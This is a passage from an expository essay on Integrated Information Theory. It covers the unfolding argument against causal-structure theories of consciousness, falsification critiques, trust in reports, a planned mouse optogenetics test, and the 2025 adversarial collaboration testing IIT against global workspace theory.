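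In general, n units over T steps become n(T + 1) units (*The price of knowing how a network computes*, 2026), so the loop's two units become eight. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers without changing when the inputs arrive or the outputs appear. But if a brain's hundred billion neurons updated every millisecond, an unfolded copy would need about 360 million billion units to run for an hour.

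A much smaller feed-forward network can be enough to match a recurrent one if the test is narrow. *The price of knowing how a network computes* compares four noisy units that all take input from one another with a one-way chain of four units. Checking only how a unit's state depends on the network's state two updates earlier would not distinguish them, but the probabilities after one update can differ by up to 48 percentage points.

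Doerig and colleagues also reverse the argument. An engineer could insert a device with an enormous φ into a feed-forward network, then add a second network that undoes the device's effect on the signals. The outputs would stay the same, but IIT would count part of the system as highly conscious. By choosing the device carefully, the engineer could build a system that reported seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

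Hanson and Walker, in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), remove feedback without adding units, by changing how a system's internal states represent its progress. For example, each coin moves the four-coin loop counter from an even-numbered state to an odd-numbered one or back, so one unit can keep track of odd and even by switching at every coin, without any signal from the other unit. The other unit records which of the two even states or two odd states the counter is in. This gives the one-way counter, which does the same job with the same number of units but has a φs of zero.

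Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory of consciousness should treat two such systems alike. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), they argue that IIT is already false if scientists judge experience by a system's sequence of overall states. If the wiring of individual units also counts, they argue, IIT is unfalsifiable. Their requirement is stronger than Chalmers's principle, which allows the dependencies among a system's parts to matter.

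### How the argument differs from fading qualia

One of Doerig and colleagues' examples looks much like Chalmers's. A surgeon replaces the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says she enjoys the sound of the rain.

Chalmers would ask whether a rational person could be so wrong about what she hears. Doerig and colleagues' unfolding argument doesn't depend on the answer, because someone who finds her mistake perfectly believable still has to say how an experiment could reveal it. Their argument also doesn't require a series of intermediate patients, and it applies to feed-forward systems that merely behave like people, which Chalmers's argument doesn't cover.

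But a claim can be true even if nobody can test it, so the unfolding argument gives no direct reason to think that the patient hears anything. Klatzmann and Doerig discuss a related view, that only biological material can support experience. They concede that it could be true in principle, but write that no scientific evidence could support it.

Doerig and colleagues also accept that φ may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. A network with feedback can do the same job with fewer neurons, so evolved brains will probably have a high φ when awake, whether or not φ has anything to do with experience. On this view, the perturbational complexity index is a useful test for doctors, but its success doesn't show that IIT is true.

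### The same problem for other theories

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument to almost every current theory. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. Researchers apply the theory to one part, such as a brain scan, to predict the subject's experience. They use the other part, such as a button press, to infer what the subject actually experienced. The result conflicts with the theory if

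$$\mathrm{inf}(o)\notin\mathrm{pred}(o)$$

Here o is all the data from the experiment, inf(o) is the inferred experience, and pred(o) is the set of experiences the theory allows.

Suppose a woman says that she sees red, and the theory predicts that she does. If reports and predictions are independent, some other possible system, perhaps a machine, gives the same report but has an internal structure for which the theory predicts something incompatible with seeing red. Researchers who go by reports alone will infer the same experience in both cases, so the theory's prediction must conflict with their inference in at least one of them. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is false or every inference from reports is wrong.

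This overstates what they prove. The woman's report could be accurate while the machine's is misleading, in which case the theory would be right about both. The theory implies only that, for every report, there is some possible system in which it would be misleading. IIT's proponents already believe this.

Tying predictions to reports doesn't solve the problem, because if a theory says people experience exactly what they can report, no report can conflict with it. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or unfalsifiable, and they suggest that some versions of global workspace theory are examples. A theory is therefore testable only if reports are reliable in the systems scientists study but not true by definition.

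Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) argue in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalism, which Doerig and colleagues want to protect. Many different algorithms can produce any given output. For example, a program could add 7 to its input and then subtract it without changing its output. Block's look-up table gives the same answers as a person without reasoning. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, nobody can test a theory that ties experience to one of these processes.

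Doerig and colleagues try to show that global workspace theory escapes this problem. They describe a feed-forward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, while other networks read from the layers. But a look-up table does not broadcast anything in this way. According to Usher and colleagues, critics of IIT have replied that the table also realizes a workspace if "workspace" is defined functionally. Usher and colleagues object that the theory would then be only about outward behaviour. They are right, and such a definition would also be a problem for Chalmers, because he thinks a look-up table need not share a person's experience.

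### Trusting reports in humans

Tsuchiya and colleagues, Negro, and Albantakis objected that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis argues that healthy adults can use their own experience to validate their reports, but that this validation would be missing in the substituted system. For example, a woman looking at a red square knows both what she sees and what she says about it.

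Usher and colleagues list three conditions for trusting someone else's report. We must have no reason to suspect a lie, the mechanisms that connect the speaker's experience to speech must be working, and the speaker must resemble us in relevant ways, such as brain structure and information processing. A feed-forward robot fails the last condition. Usher and colleagues add that the largely feed-forward cerebellum seems to have no particular role in human consciousness, which makes them more doubtful about the robot.

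They also deny that evidence from inside the brain has to be circular. A researcher could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in her own visual cortex and notice whether her experience changed, without having to assume that feedback matters. This is a good answer to step 4, but, as with anaesthesia, a functionalist would expect the same change.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that pure first-person experience cannot be the foundation of a science because scientists can measure it only through reports, brain activity, and the relationship between the two. Much like Moon and Pae, they add that IIT gives people a reason to distrust the reports on which its axioms rest. According to Usher and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues also offer a version of the unfolding argument that replaces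 the unfolded network with a computer simulation of a brain. That version needs far fewer parts, and its subject is essentially Shanahan's patient.

Herzog and colleagues are right that one person's private knowledge can't settle a scientific dispute. But both sides already trust the reports of healthy adults, and those reports can be reliable even if reports in other cases aren't, just as a thermometer can be accurate at some temperatures and not others.

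Kleiner and Hoel object that if we trusted only human reports, we would have to ignore the behaviour of every other creature, even an octopus that acts as if it is in pain. We wouldn't, because behaviour is evidence of experience if it is more likely with the experience than without it. Suppose an octopus would guard an injured arm 90% of the time if it felt pain and 30% of the time if it didn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should become 75% confident that it feels pain after seeing it guard the arm. A computer that reproduces a person's replies will complain of a headache whether or not it feels one, so its complaint isn't evidence that it does.

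It is harder to say which similarities to humans make a system's reports trustworthy. A faithful simulation resembles us in functional organization but not in causal structure. Healthy adults share both, so we can't tell from their reports which one makes those reports trustworthy.

Brain implants may make this a practical question. Klatzmann and Doerig mention a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the patient's visual cortex with electrodes. IIT's proponents can accept that report because the electrodes act on living neurons. They would have more reason to doubt such a report if a conventional processor took over the work of the visual cortex, and nothing the patient said could remove that doubt.

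### Switching off silent neurons

Kleiner and Hoel suspect that a human brain could also change in a way that matters to a theory while the person's reports stay the same. Disabling silent neurons would be such a change under IIT, which predicts that it would alter experience without altering any activity.

Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, describe a plan to test this in mice whose neurons contain a protein that lets light switch them off:

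1. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. It licks a spout on the left or right to show on which side the midpoint between them lies.
2. On some trials, a projector lights up the parts of the left primary visual cortex that are not responding to the patches.
3. The light goes off after about 200 milliseconds, before activity related to the mouse's response spreads through the visual cortex.
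4. The researchers repeat the test at three levels of background activity. At the lowest, the unresponsive neurons are almost silent. At the next, they fire too weakly to have a measurable effect on other areas. At the highest, they fire normally.

IIT predicts that the mouse will be unable to place patches on its right, as if that side of space had collapsed, even if the disabled neurons were silent. Neurorepresentationalism, a theory on which experience consists of the brain's best model of its surroundings, predicts this only if the neurons were active enough to affect others. Active inference, which emphasizes how the brain chooses actions to reduce uncertainty, predicts some change in speed or accuracy but no collapse. Takahashi and colleagues expect mice to answer correctly about 70% of the time without the light and, if IIT is right, less than 30% of the time with it. The team was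 at an early stage of collecting data in February 2025.

In the purest version of this test, the disabled neurons would have sent no signals anyway and the light affects nothing else, so every other neuron receives the same signals as before. The mouse must then lick as it would have done without the light, which means its report can't show whether its experience changed.

If the mice make more mistakes, some activity must therefore have changed. Perhaps the light prevented a few spikes or affected neighbouring cells. Proponents of the rival theories could say that this change explained the result. If the mice perform as well as before, IIT's registered prediction fails, but its proponents could still say that the right side of space disappeared from the mouse's experience for a fifth of a second without affecting its behaviour, as in the case of the replaced patient.

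Comparing activity levels makes the experiment more useful than this suggests. If performance fell just as far when the neurons were almost silent as when they were firing normally, the drop would be difficult to attribute to their activity. If the drop became smaller as activity decreased, the rival theories would explain it better.

Another approach would be to disable the neurons for longer and let a human subject explore what was missing. She might attend to an empty part of a screen and judge its size. Her report might change, because neurons that would have responded to this effort could no longer do so. But the test would then no longer be limited to neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Chalmers would also expect a change, so the result would not favour IIT over his view.

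*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a related experiment, which tests IIT's prediction that differences in connectivity distort experienced space even without neural activity. Participants don't have to report a change as it happens. But their judgments about the distortion still have to come from firing neurons, so the results can't isolate a difference in experience that has no effect on activity.

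### The adversarial collaboration of 2025

The claims IIT's proponents make about activity in ordinary brains are easier to test. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both theories. Supporters of the theories agreed in advance which results would count against each one, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data. Its authors include Tononi and Koch for IIT, Stanislas Dehaene for global neuronal workspace theory, and Chalmers. According to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in broadcasting information.

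The study had 256 participants. Researchers used fMRI on 120 of them and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, on 102. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at clear images of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few particular targets.

| Question | IIT's prediction and result | Workspace theory's prediction and result |
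|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | At the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. The results agreed. | Also in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers found the image's category there, but not its identity, and at most weak signs of its orientation. |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity lasts as long as the image. This passed the agreed test, but information about orientation faded early. | Activity flares up when the image appears and again when it disappears. The predicted second burst was missing. |
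| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back of the cortex, for as long as the image lasts. The synchrony was brief. | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly. The agreed measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. |

The researchers regard the lack of sustained synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing response when the image disappeared as the greatest problem for the workspace theory. The missing response is harder to blame on the method, because the same analysis found the predicted pair of responses elsewhere in the brain but at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes. The main test of IIT's synchrony prediction had few electrodes in the earliest visual areas. One follow-up analysis had only 12 there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

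*Beyond Cortical Signatures* also concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully upheld, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name either theory the winner.

These results show that experiments can count against IIT without relying on a machine's report. The researchers didn't ask about experience on every trial. They assumed that people looking directly at a clear image would see it, and supported this with a surprise memory test in a separate experiment. Their method is close to the one Usher and colleagues recommend.

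But nobody calculated φs or Φ. The study tested predictions by IIT's proponents about where in the brain the main complex is and how it behaves. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that theorists could keep it while changing their claims about the brain. A functionalist could also accept that experience depends on the back of the cortex and still expect it to survive the replacement of neurons with chips.

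### Whether IIT is scientific

Some researchers had already called IIT pseudoscience. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* says they cited the theory's claim that a grid of logic gates could be conscious even while inactive. It adds that no prediction specific to IIT had quickly proved true.

The dispute reached *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) argue that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Doerig, Herzog and Hanson are among the many co-signatories. Tononi and colleagues describe a clash of two paradigms in a paper in the same journal.

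*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes a distinction between "weak" IIT, which concerns how integrated information correlates with consciousness in brains, and "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with a cause-effect structure. Weak IIT is clearly testable, and a prediction its proponents made about the brain has just failed. The charge that no experiment could test the theory is much more plausible against strong IIT, because strong IIT is the part that denies experience to a simulated brain.

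Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance has the same weakness, since a silicon isomorph would make the same reports even if he were wrong about its experience. If IIT is unscientific because nobody can check what it implies about such cases, so is his principle. The critics could answer that Chalmers at least takes the isomorph's reports at face value, as scientists normally do with people. But scientists adopted that practice with human subjects, and the dispute is over whether to extend it to silicon.

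Both theories may still be worth testing on humans, as Usher and colleagues propose for theories of consciousness generally. Animals are a natural next step, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on non-human primates and mice. A patient considering a silicon brain could not learn from either kind of experiment whether she would experience anything afterwards.
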